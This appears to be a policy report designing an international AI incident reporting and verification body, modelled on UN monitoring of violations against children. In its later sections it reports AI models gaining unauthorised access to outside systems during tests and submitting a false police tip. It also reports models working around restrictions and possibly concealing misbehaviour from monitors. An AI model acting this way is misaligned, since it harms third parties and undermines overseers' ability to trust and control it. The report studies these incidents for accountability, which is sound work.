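Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they do not fit a system built around incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. Some people in any population that large will be ill, so the figure does not establish that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. But if ChatGPT worsens the symptoms of even a small share of them, the total harm is considerable, and it may not be visible in any single conversation.

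Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition. A rule that escalates cases of widespread harm would apply to it permanently, and officials would soon ignore the alerts, whereas a rule that requires a distinct event would never apply. The researchers propose tolerance-based monitoring, which they take from finance. Banks expect some fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set level. An AI developer would likewise track the rate of a particular harm and report a sudden rise, a sustained increase or a breach of a fixed limit.

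The proposal depends on steps that nobody has yet taken. Developers would first have to agree on categories. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic has looked for conversations with the potential to disempower users. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 interactions, and the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can compare that figure with OpenAI's because the categories differ. Developers would then have to monitor continuously instead of publishing occasional studies, and someone would have to set the tolerances.

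The fixed limit matters most because, if developers only had to report changes, a service that had always harmed many users would have nothing to report, while a safer service whose harms rose slightly would come under scrutiny. An outside body should also set the limits, because a developer that chose its own could treat its current rate of harm as normal.

### Counts, rates and severity

A threshold for listing has to take account of a developer's size. Suppose an AI body has verified one year's incidents at two invented developers. Northgate has 200 million users and 40 incidents, which put 39 people in hospital and killed one. Elmfield has 500,000 users and five incidents, which put three people in hospital and killed two.

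| Rule | Northgate | Elmfield | Worse record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 40 | 5 | Northgate |
| Incidents per million users | 0.2 | 10 | Elmfield |
| Number of deaths | 1 | 2 | Elmfield |
| Severity score, one death = 20 hospital cases | 59 | 43 | Northgate |
| Severity score, one death = 50 hospital cases | 89 | 103 | Elmfield |

Northgate's record is eight times worse than Elmfield's by count, but Elmfield's is 50 times worse by rate. On the severity score, Elmfield ranks worse if one death is treated as equal to more than 36 hospital cases, and Northgate ranks worse if the number is lower. Evidence can't settle that number, so states would have to agree on it, or avoid scores and treat deaths separately.

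The UN does not adjust its counts for the size of an army. This makes sense for child recruitment, because no rate of it is acceptable. But a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in some serious incidents even if its developer is careful, so an unadjusted count would produce a list of the most popular products.

A pure rate has the opposite fault, because Northgate could have 2,000 incidents a year before its rate matched Elmfield's. Rates are also unreliable for small developers. At Northgate's rate, a company with 500,000 users would average 0.1 incidents a year, so roughly one such company in ten would have at least one by chance. A single incident would make that company's rate ten times Northgate's but would be almost no evidence about its safety. Elmfield's five incidents are much harder to attribute to chance, because if incidents occur independently, the probability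 of five or more at Northgate's rate is below one in ten million.

The EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms combine both measures. One criterion is whether a failure affects more than 10 per cent of a firm's users or more than 100,000 clients, so it can apply to small firms as well as large ones. An AI body could adapt this by requiring at least three linked incidents in a year, plus either 20 in total or more than five per million users. If the incidents at each developer shared a cause, both Northgate and Elmfield would qualify. These figures are illustrative. The rate would depend on user numbers that the companies hold, and a developer that counted everyone who had ever opened an account would look much safer than one that counted weekly users.

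### One catastrophe, and the question of intent

Neither these rules nor the pattern test would list a developer whose only incident killed 200 people. Waiting for a second disaster of that size is hard to defend, and SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to a single incident. On the other hand, a list is meant to change ongoing conduct. A party can leave the UN list only after a full reporting cycle without the violations, and a company with one past disaster might meet that condition without changing anything. The disaster may also have been caused by an attacker whom no reasonable precaution would have stopped.

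The UN names some parties without listing them, and the AI body could do the same. After a verified catastrophe, the body could immediately publish its findings and name the organisations responsible. It would list a company only if the company had known about the fault beforehand or had failed to correct it by a set date. In the worst cases, a single event would then be enough for listing, but not on the basis of the death toll alone.

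The presumption of intent is harder to apply to AI. It suits an army that recruits children, but developers seldom want their products to hurt people. If the AI body had to find intent, it could list almost nobody for an accident, and in cases of deliberate misuse the user usually intends the harm, not the developer. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because assessors can rarely establish it early and do not need it to decide how to respond. The World Health Organization's rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. This reasoning works for an emergency response but is weaker for a public list, because without any requirement of fault, developers could be listed even if they had taken every reasonable precaution.

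The test for listing a developer could be whether it knew about the harm, instead of whether it intended it. Once the AI body had verified a group of linked incidents, it would notify the developer, allow a fixed period for correction, and list the developer if the same failure recurred. The UN's warnings of June 2026 work similarly. A developer that changes nothing after such a notice has made a choice, even if it never wanted the harm. The rule would also have to cover faults that a competent developer would have found, because otherwise companies would benefit from not looking for them.

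## Collecting reports and protecting the people who make them

The UN accepts alerts about violations from almost anyone, but only trained monitors who are independent of the warring parties may turn an alert into a case. An AI reporting body could divide the work the same way. It would have more trouble getting alerts, because the people who know most about an AI failure often work for the company that could be put on the list.

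### Who can alert the UN

A country task force receives alerts from hospitals, aid organisations, reliable news reports, and families who come to a UN office for help. UN employees with unrelated jobs, such as drivers and sanitation officers, also pass on what they hear. The UN guidance in the MRM Toolkit's *Monitoring* allows even a government department or an armed group to send an alert, although neither may take part in the monitoring.

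A driver who hears about an abducted boy reports it but does not interview the family. A monitor with specific training then takes over. Only specialists may interview victims of sexual violence.

Accepting reports from anyone also attracts false ones. Where a programme for former child soldiers offers attractive benefits, some children or their carers may falsely claim a link to an armed group. The UN therefore expects task forces to make their own inquiries rather than depend only on people who come forward. An AI body would hear from competitors and from people suing a developer, who also stand to gain from a report. It should still accept their alerts, since it would verify each one before counting it.

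### What monitors record and what they leave out

Aid organisations that already keep detailed case files can continue to use their own forms, provided they report an agreed minimum:

- the kind of source, such as a parent or a witness, but not necessarily a name
- the date and place of the violation, and the number of children involved
- the nature of the violation, the party responsible and a detailed description
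- any action that someone has already taken
- a profile of each child where possible, including age, sex, ethnicity and whether the child is displaced
- the date of the interview and, when possible, the monitor's identification

Before an interview, monitors explain what the information is for and what the family will and will not gain by giving it. They must not promise that the child's own situation will improve, and must explain that the interview is not necessarily meant to lead to a prosecution. They describe what information they would share and ask for consent to share it. They may need separate consent, preferably in writing, to raise the case with a government or a human rights body.

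Monitors should conduct interviews in private. If a crowd has gathered to listen, the monitor has to tell everyone that confidentiality is impossible. The UN strongly advises against tape recorders, and in dangerous areas monitors write up their notes back at the office.

The task force needs a child's profile but not the child's name. The partner organisation that conducted the interview can keep the name and address, and the task force can go back to it with questions. The United Nations field manual also recommends replacing the names of monitors and their organisations with codes and keeping the key in a separate location. The same codes can protect victims and witnesses. Someone who seized the central records would then find no names, although in a small village a child's age, ethnicity and date of abduction might still identify the family.

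Organisations that avoid formal membership for their own safety can still contribute to the task force's work. Others have a smaller role, such as sending alerts or introducing monitors to a community.

Most of this would work for AI. The minimum record could cover the product, the dates, the harm, the people affected, and any evidence and who holds it. Few users know which version of a model they used, so the form should ask for the name of the app and the time of use, and leave investigators to identify the version. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report. They also point out that the "end date" on the European Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.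 *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports asking for more documents for more severe incidents, which would keep the form short for minor ones.

Chat transcripts need care because they can reveal a person's workplace, medical history and family quarrels. Removing the name may not be enough, since researchers have recovered sensitive details from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. A hospital or consumer group could hold the transcript, as the UN's partners hold names, and send the AI body only a summary until an investigator needs the original.

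### Where the UN's intake breaks down

This system works only where monitors can reach people who feel safe enough to talk. Besides the attacks on monitors, the United Nations reported attacks on community leaders and human rights defenders in 2026. Local employees usually face more danger than foreign colleagues. A child's family can also suffer reprisals for a report someone else made.

The funding cuts and mission closures of 2025 weakened reporting in more ways than by removing full-time monitors. Peace missions' child protection advisers often coordinate the task force and draft its reports, and mission patrols pick up information in places that aid workers seldom reach. At a January 2026 meeting described in Watchlist's *Report of the Annual Policy Workshop on Children and Armed Conflict* (2026), participants noted that the cuts had also reduced outreach to vulnerable children. Many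 alerts come from people who provide services, so the UN loses a source of information whenever a clinic closes. More missions are due to shrink or close, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

Despite the record number of children affected, verified violations fell from 41,370 in 2024 to 38,558 in 2025, perhaps partly because the UN could no longer verify as many. The size of that effect is hard to measure. An AI body would have the same difficulty if, for instance, a large hospital network stopped sending reports. It should publish how many countries, languages and partner organisations its reports come from alongside its counts, so that readers do not mistake a loss of coverage for an improvement in safety.

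### Who could report an AI harm

Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see every sign of harm from an AI system. They cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Harm to a user is probably harder for software to detect than a service fault, because it often happens after the conversation has ended.

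| Source | What it can see | What may stop it from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Usage logs, internal tests, decisions to delay a fix | Fear of dismissal; confidentiality agreements; being one of the few who knew |
| Deployers | How staff or customers used the system, and what happened next | Fear of liability; dependence on the developer; no view inside the model |
| Users and families | The harm, and often the conversation that preceded it | They may not suspect the AI system or know where to report |
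| Outside researchers | Faults they can reproduce, sometimes in several models | Risk of a lawsuit or a closed account; they seldom see who was harmed |
| Courts | Sworn testimony and internal company documents | Cases take years; settlements and court orders can keep evidence secret |
| Hospitals | Injuries, and clusters of similar cases | Patient confidentiality; lack of time; records that rarely mention AI |
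| Security agencies | Theft of model weights; misuse by criminals or foreign states | Secrecy about sources; reluctance to expose a company from their own country |

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, drew lessons for AI from incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail and healthcare. They favour collecting reports from many kinds of people when knowledge is as scattered as it is in AI. In the longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025) give the example of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, an estimated 91 per cent of which are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten other systems contribute. Air traffic employees supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent from other sources. The share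 of incidents reported would probably be much lower for AI, because a chatbot's part in a suicide, unlike a bird strike, may not be obvious to anyone.

Users are unlikely to contact an international body themselves. In a European Commission poll about faulty products, 81 per cent of consumers who had reported a problem went to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a public authority. Wei and Heim found that some model developers have no channel for users to report harm. An AI body could ask developers and deployers to provide one and to give each user a copy of their report to forward, so that the company alone would not decide whether anyone else heard about the complaint.

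Hospitals may be the easiest of these sources to add. They already supply alerts to the UN, and a nurse could ask a patient with an unusual overdose whether an AI system had recommended the dose. The hospital could then report the product, date and injury to the AI body without naming the patient. Ten similar reports from different cities would justify an investigation, though they would not prove that the advice caused the overdoses.

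### Whistleblower protection in the EU and California

Company staff can see the most, but they risk a great deal by reporting. The EU protects them more broadly than California does. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and prohibits dismissal, demotion and other retaliation. If a worker suffers such treatment after reporting, the employer has to prove it had another reason. Workers can report to an authority without complaining internally first, and the AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

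The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or certain colleagues with authority over the problem. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These rules would probably not protect a salesperson who learns that a chatbot has encouraged several suicides. California's general whistleblower law might, but it mainly covers suspected violations of law.

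Neither the EU directive nor SB 53 is written for confidential reports to an international body. The directive protects people who report to national and EU authorities and, under stricter conditions, those who disclose to the public. Before inviting company staff to report, an AI body should ask governments to extend legal protection to people who report to it. Until they do, it should warn staff that they may have no protection, just as UN monitors avoid promising families too much.

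Codes alone would not protect an engineer who reported a test result that only four people had seen. Before raising the result with the company, the AI body could look for another source, such as a deployer's records. If it found none, the engineer should decide whether to risk being identified.

### Confidential learning or public naming

Reporting systems can serve two purposes, which Wei and Heim call safety learning and accountability. The first uses reports to help others avoid the same failure, and the second uses them to hold someone responsible for harm. Few systems do both, because people are less willing to describe their own mistakes to an organisation that can punish them.

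The best-known learning system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential accounts of mistakes and hazards to NASA, which has no power to regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

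Aviation regulators have learned through these reports of hazards they did not hear about elsewhere. Evidence from medicine also suggests that legal risk discourages reporting. In one survey, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured intentions, though, and Wei and Heim note that fear of exposure persists even in anonymous systems.

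The American rail regulator set up a confidential reporting system similar to the one for aviation, also run by NASA, but by 2022 only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI companies may be just as reluctant. They compete hard and guard technical details, and their staff mostly lack the labour unions that help run other aviation reporting programmes.

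The evidence for accountability comes mainly from mandatory reporting. When American states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent, possibly because companies took more care. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent. But accountability can also leave less to report, because companies that fear lawsuits sometimes keep fewer records.

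None of these studies tested whether an international list would discourage companies from reporting. The UN's experience does not settle the question, because its mechanism does not depend on armies to report their own violations. A nurse who reports an abduction may fear revenge, but the list would name the armed group, not the nurse's employer. In AI, the threat of being listed would mainly deter companies, while employees would have more to fear from their employer. Employees therefore need protection whether or not there is a list, and a confidential channel for companies is worth having only if they would use it.

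### A design with two channels

Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both purposes could require separate systems. An AI body could therefore run a learning channel for faults and near misses and a case channel for actual harm. The table applies the seven dimensions of their framework to each channel.

| Dimension | Learning channel | Case channel |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Help others avoid the same failure | Establish what happened and who was responsible |
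| Who reports, and to whom | Company staff, developers, deployers and researchers, to an organisation with no say over listing | Anyone, to the AI body's investigators |
| Type of incident | Safety and rights; security flaws under restricted access | Safety, rights and security |
| How far the risk developed | Faults and near misses | Serious harm, or deliberate concealment of a near miss |
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless national laws require companies to send reports |
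| Anonymity | Confidential, with names deleted after any follow-up questions | Confidential; anonymous tips accepted as leads |
| What happens afterwards | Warnings and published lessons | Verification, then possibly naming and listing |

Most reports to a learning channel would never become cases. At one hospital, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A body that accepted only reports of serious harm would miss most early warnings.

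Both channels should normally be confidential, meaning that only a few staff know who made the report. If reports are anonymous, investigators may be unable to ask follow-up questions. Both channels also need to restrict access to descriptions of security flaws, which could help an attacker if published.

The two channels should have separate staff and databases, but they could share an entry point. The US Coast Guard runs a national centre that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each to the right agency. US cybersecurity has no such arrangement, and 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found similar fragmentation in healthcare. At a shared entry point for AI, people would need to see what protection each channel offers before entering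 any information.

If the AI body could run only one channel at first, it should probably start with the case channel. Hospitals, families and researchers could use it without developers' cooperation, whereas the learning channel could receive as few reports as the railway system did. One argument for the opposite order is that the FAA built trust by involving the aviation industry from the start, and companies may never trust an organisation that began by accusing them. But that trust would be worth less if building it left serious harms uninvestigated for several years.

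### What may pass between the channels

The organisation running the learning channel should publish its disclosure rules before it accepts any reports. By default, nothing that identified a person or company would leave the channel. The organisation could still issue general warnings, for example that a common safeguard fails when users switch languages, and the AI body's investigators would read these when everyone else did. Anyone who wanted a particular report to reach the investigators could agree to this in writing.

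Confidentiality should have exceptions for imminent danger to life, serious harm that has already happened, and deliberate wrongdoing. NASA makes similar exceptions for accidents and crimes, and passes those reports on with the names attached. An AI body should be more cautious, because the person reporting may be an employee describing a company's misconduct rather than their own. It would give investigators the product, the date and the nature of the harm, but not the person's name.

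A disclosure officer at the learning organisation should decide whether an exception applies, with the agreement of an independent reviewer such as a retired judge. The investigators could ask for a disclosure but could not order one, and companies could not block one. The officer would record the reasons for each disclosure and would tell the person who made the report before disclosing anything, unless the delay could lead to a death. The learning organisation would publish the number of disclosures each year.

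Investigators should treat what they receive as a lead and prove the case from other evidence. They should also remain free to investigate any event they discover independently. Otherwise, a company could avoid being listed by reporting every embarrassing incident to the learning channel first.

Information could move more freely from investigators to the learning organisation than the other way. Once investigators had verified a case, they could send the organisation the technical cause and the remedy, without personal details that the victims had not agreed to share. They would not disclose security flaws until the affected developers had fixed them.

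Hiding a company's identity would be harder than hiding a pilot's in aviation reporting. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so one technical detail could identify the developer. The learning organisation might have to wait for similar reports from several companies before publishing a lesson, unless the delay would put people in danger.

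## Verifying an incident

The UN counts a violation only after its staff have checked the evidence against a minimum standard. An AI reporting body could use much of that standard to establish that someone was harmed. It would need further rules to establish what the AI system did, because that evidence is mostly digital, easy to forge or delete, and often held by the company under investigation.

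### The UN's evidence standard

To check the alert about the 14-year-old boy whom fighters took from his village, a monitor following the MRM Toolkit would first work out how close each source was to the event. The boy, a neighbour who saw the abduction and any fighter who admits to it are primary sources. An aunt who only heard about it is a supporting source, as is a teacher, doctor or journalist. The toolkit treats primary sources as always more reliable, although a frightened witness at night can be less accurate than a hospital record from the next morning.

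The monitor then cross-checks the account against other sources, such as a second witness, a photograph or a medical record. The sources must be independent of each other. If three villagers heard the story from the aunt, the monitor still has only one source.

Next, the monitor judges whether the account is credible. The monitor asks each witness how they know what they described, including where they were standing, whether it was day or night, what language the fighters spoke, and why they think the fighters belonged to a particular group. A uniform may not identify the group, since fighters sometimes wear an enemy's uniform to shift the blame. The monitor also repeats questions in different words, looks for contradictions and considers the witness's political loyalties. If the boy's age is in doubt, the monitor can ask how old his siblings are or when he left primary school. Security specialists,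 peacekeepers and human rights experts can add what they know about the area.

Finally, designated reviewers in the country task force check the information, and the task force's chairs endorse it. The Secretary-General and the most senior UN official in the country answer for the accuracy of the published reports, which gives the chairs a reason to reject weak cases.

Several sources are ideal, but a single primary source is enough if it meets all three of these conditions:

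- the testimony comes from a victim, a perpetrator or a direct eyewitness
- a trained and reliable monitor finds it credible
- a designated reviewer in the task force confirms it

A police report, medical report or other official record can sometimes replace the interview if the task force finds it credible. The UN allows this especially in cases of sexual violence, where it can spare a child from describing the attack again. When information is credible but the task force has not fully verified it, or cannot, it may still report the case as "alleged" or "subject to verification".

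The UN requires less to verify an incident than a criminal court would to convict someone. A prosecutor normally has to prove one person's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defence can question the witnesses. The UN only has to link the act to an armed force or group, and it does not tell that group who spoke to its monitors. These looser requirements make it safer for people to talk and let the UN work in places where no court functions. The UN could not hold trials for the tens of thousands of violations it now verifies each year.

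The lower standard also makes errors more likely. Verification relies heavily on the judgement of individual monitors, who might disagree about the same witness, and the accused party cannot cross-examine anyone. This risk is acceptable in a process that leads to publicity and negotiation rather than directly to punishment. If governments wanted to fine or ban a company because of an AI body's findings, a court or regulator should examine the evidence afresh.

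### Why verified totals are a minimum

The true number of violations is higher than the UN's verified total, and in Gaza the gap may be very large. The 2026 UN report lists 2,668 verified killings of Palestinian children there, and mentions reports of 4,588 more that the UN had not yet verified. If the UN confirmed them all, the worldwide total of 6,266 children killed would rise by 73 per cent.

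Comparing such totals can therefore mislead. Suppose monitors verify 20 per cent of 1,000 violations in country A and 70 per cent of 400 in country B. The published totals would be 200 for A and 280 for B, so B would look 40 per cent worse even though A had two and a half times as many violations.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If violations in country A fell to 800 the next year while better access raised the share verified to 30 per cent, the published total would rise from 200 to 240.

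Late verification also distorts the annual totals, because the UN counts violations in the year it verifies them, even if they occurred earlier. Suppose 100 violations occur in each of two years. In the first year, monitors verify 40 of that year's violations. In the second, they verify 30 more from the first year and 40 new ones. The total rises by 75 per cent, from 40 to 70, although the number of violations that occurred each year stayed the same.

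With AI, these distortions could penalise the more responsible companies. A developer that keeps good logs and cooperates would have more of its incidents verified than one that deletes its records. An AI body should therefore not rank companies by verified totals alone. It should assign each incident to the year it happened, revise earlier years as new cases come in, and publish the number of pending and rejected reports beside the verified total.

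The body could sometimes estimate how many cases it has missed. Suppose hospitals report 60 cases of a particular harm, users separately report 50, and 15 cases appear in both sets. Users have reported a quarter of the hospitals' cases. If they also reported a quarter of all cases, the true number is about 200, although the two sets together contain only 95. Researchers have used this method to estimate animal populations and deaths in war. It assumes that the two sources are independent, so if hospitals encourage patients to report, the overlap grows and the estimate will be too low. The body should present such estimates separately from the verified total.

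### Evidence of what an AI system did

In an AI case, investigators have to establish that the harm happened, that the AI system produced a particular output or took a particular action, and that this contributed to the harm. The UN's methods suit the first task, since an investigator can interview a patient and read the hospital record. The user is often the only person who saw the output, so investigators need records of it as well as testimony.

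| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Company logs | When the system ran, what it did and which safety filters reacted | Routine deletion; incomplete searches; tampering by staff, an intruder or the AI system |
| Model version and settings | Which model ran, and with what instructions, tools and filters | Unannounced updates; retirement of the old model; a deployer changing its settings |
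| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and how the system answered | Forged or cropped screenshots; deleted chats; missing earlier messages |
| Victim's records | The injury or loss, and when it occurred | No mention of AI; backdated entries; limits on sharing medical data |
| Reproduction of the behaviour | That the system can fail in this way, and roughly how often | A different version or different settings; chance |
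| Independent expert review | Whether the proposed explanation fits the evidence | Conflicts of interest; access only to files the company selected |

Logs are usually the best record of an AI system's actions, but investigators can miss evidence if they search only some of them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

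Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other cases of similar or worse severity. This search was far more thorough, although Claude might miss the same problems as the Claude models whose transcripts it reviewed. The fourth incident had come to light because the company was preparing to show files to an outsider, which is a good argument for letting investigators decide what to search.

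AI systems may also interfere with the evidence. In October 2026, METR warned that these systems were starting to cover up misbehaviour, and argued that companies should treat the tools that record an AI system's actions as critical to security. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

A user's screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text on a web page before capturing it. The user could instead open the conversation in front of an investigator or let the company release its stored copy. If either matches the screenshot, the user probably did not invent the exchange.

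Investigators should not treat a model's explanation of its own behaviour as witness testimony. SecurityWeek reported that, after one of Anthropic's incidents, the model consistently answered that it had believed its actions were part of the authorised test. Unlike a human witness, a model normally has no memory of the event and works only from the text it is given, so its answer is a new interpretation of the transcript. The reasoning the model wrote during the incident is better evidence, though it may leave out some of what caused the behaviour. In that incident, 87 per cent of the reasoning treated the targets as part of the exercise, and 1 per cent raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party.

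### When a failure cannot be reproduced

Investigators can also run the system again to see whether it repeats the failure. A repeat shows that the system can fail this way, but does not prove that it did so in the reported incident.

They can also change one detail at a time to test an explanation. Anthropic did this with a transcript from one of its four incidents. It rewrote parts of the transcript to give the model stronger evidence that it was dealing with real systems. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, which weakens the explanation that it had mistaken a real target for a simulated one. Anthropic published the transcript so others could build on the analysis.

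Failing to reproduce an incident is weaker evidence than reproducing it, because chatbots generate their words partly at random and the same question can produce different answers. If a dangerous answer appears once in 1,000 attempts on average, an investigator who tries 100 times has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. It would take about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that received a million such questions a day would give the dangerous answer about 1,000 times.

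The company may also have updated the model or its filters since the incident, and the original answer may have depended on earlier messages, saved information about the user or a web page that no longer exists. Investigators should publish which version they tested, its settings and the number of attempts. If they can't reproduce the answer after many attempts with the original version and settings, the behaviour is probably rare. If they can't reproduce it with a newer version, the company may have fixed the problem.

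### Graded labels

An AI body would need more labels than "verified" and "alleged", because it might be certain about the harm and much less certain about the AI system's part in it. It could use the following set:

| Label | Evidence needed | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | An account that falls within the body's scope, not yet checked | A lead for investigators |
| Credible but unverified | A source that a trained investigator finds credible, without enough confirmation | Counted separately; cannot support a listing |
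| Verified | A primary source or official record of the harm; two independent sources for what the AI system did; a plausible link between them; a reviewer's confirmation | Counted in the verified total; can support a listing |
| Verified and explained | All of the above, plus preserved logs or a successful reproduction showing how the failure happened, and agreement from an independent expert | Can also support demands for a particular technical change |
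| Unresolved | Important evidence is missing, or the company has withheld it | Published with the reason |
| Rejected | Reliable evidence contradicts the report | Counted separately; any earlier publication corrected |

Deciding whether a link between an AI system and a harm is plausible would require judgement much like a UN monitor's. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient collapses that evening after taking exactly that amount, the link is strong. It would be much weaker if the patient fell ill three months later and was taking several other medicines.

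Requiring two sources to verify the AI system's role is stricter than the UN's minimum of one witness. This is reasonable because most AI services create records and screenshots are easy to fake. But the rule should have an exception when a company has destroyed its records or refuses to release them, because otherwise a company could prevent verification by deleting its logs. In those cases, the AI body could accept credible testimony together with whatever remains on the user's device.

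The body should judge the evidence itself, however official its source appears. For example, the OECD's public monitor has an entry on the security incidents at Anthropic, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Its summary is marked as AI-generated, with a notice that it should not be treated as the OECD's official view. It covers three affected organisations but not the fourth incident. The entry alone would justify only the label "reported", but Anthropic's disclosures and confirmation from the affected organisations could support a higher label.

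### The false tip in Philadelphia

A minor incident on 18 July 2026 is a useful test of the labels. An Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the murders.

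Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported. That was 81 days after the event, and the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of incident, including models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company left out the names of the affected organisations and gave less detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

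Under the UN's minimum standard, Anthropic's admission would resemble testimony from a perpetrator. It is fairly credible because the company had little to gain by inventing the story. The police records are a second source. They also support the claim that Anthropic's system sent the tip, since the company could hardly have known about an unpublished submission otherwise. If a reviewer confirmed the evidence, an AI body could label each claim separately:

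| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic system submitted a false tip | The company's admission and the matching police record | Verified |
| Nobody forwarded the tip to the police | The website's records, as described by the police | Verified |
| The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, carrying out an automated task | The company's account | Credible but unverified |
| The model submitted no false tips to other police websites | No independent evidence | Unresolved |

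The tip evidently did not mislead any detectives, so the event would count as a near miss and belong in the learning channel, even though the evidence for it is good. The police still objected, saying that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

An outsider who had only the public accounts could not check:

- the full transcript, including any instruction that forbade the model to submit forms
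- the model's exact version, settings and tools
- when Anthropic's staff first noticed the tip, and therefore how much of the 81 days they spent deciding what to do
- how many other websites the model visited during the same exercise, and what it did there
- whether Anthropic's search for similar cases was complete

The same gap makes it hard to check Anthropic's explanation of the cause. The company attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. To test whether this explains the Philadelphia tip, an investigator would need the transcript and a way to rerun the same model.

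The cross-check with police records was possible only because the police spoke publicly. If they had not, readers would have had only one company's account of an incident on an unnamed website.

### Evidence held by the company under review

Investigators could fill most of these gaps only with access to the company's files. METR had such access in 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR faced the same difficulty of relying on evidence that belonged to the company, although its study did not concern a harmful incident.

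Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

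METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but readers could not see most of the evidence for this. METR explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

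METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended heavily on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Even with these limits, METR's access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section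 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In May, METR (2026) had also found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. So a reviewer that depends on a company for access can still disagree with it in public, although the company may refuse access next time.

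The redactions then led to a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. Byrne replied the same day under the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish material is not necessarily a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee.

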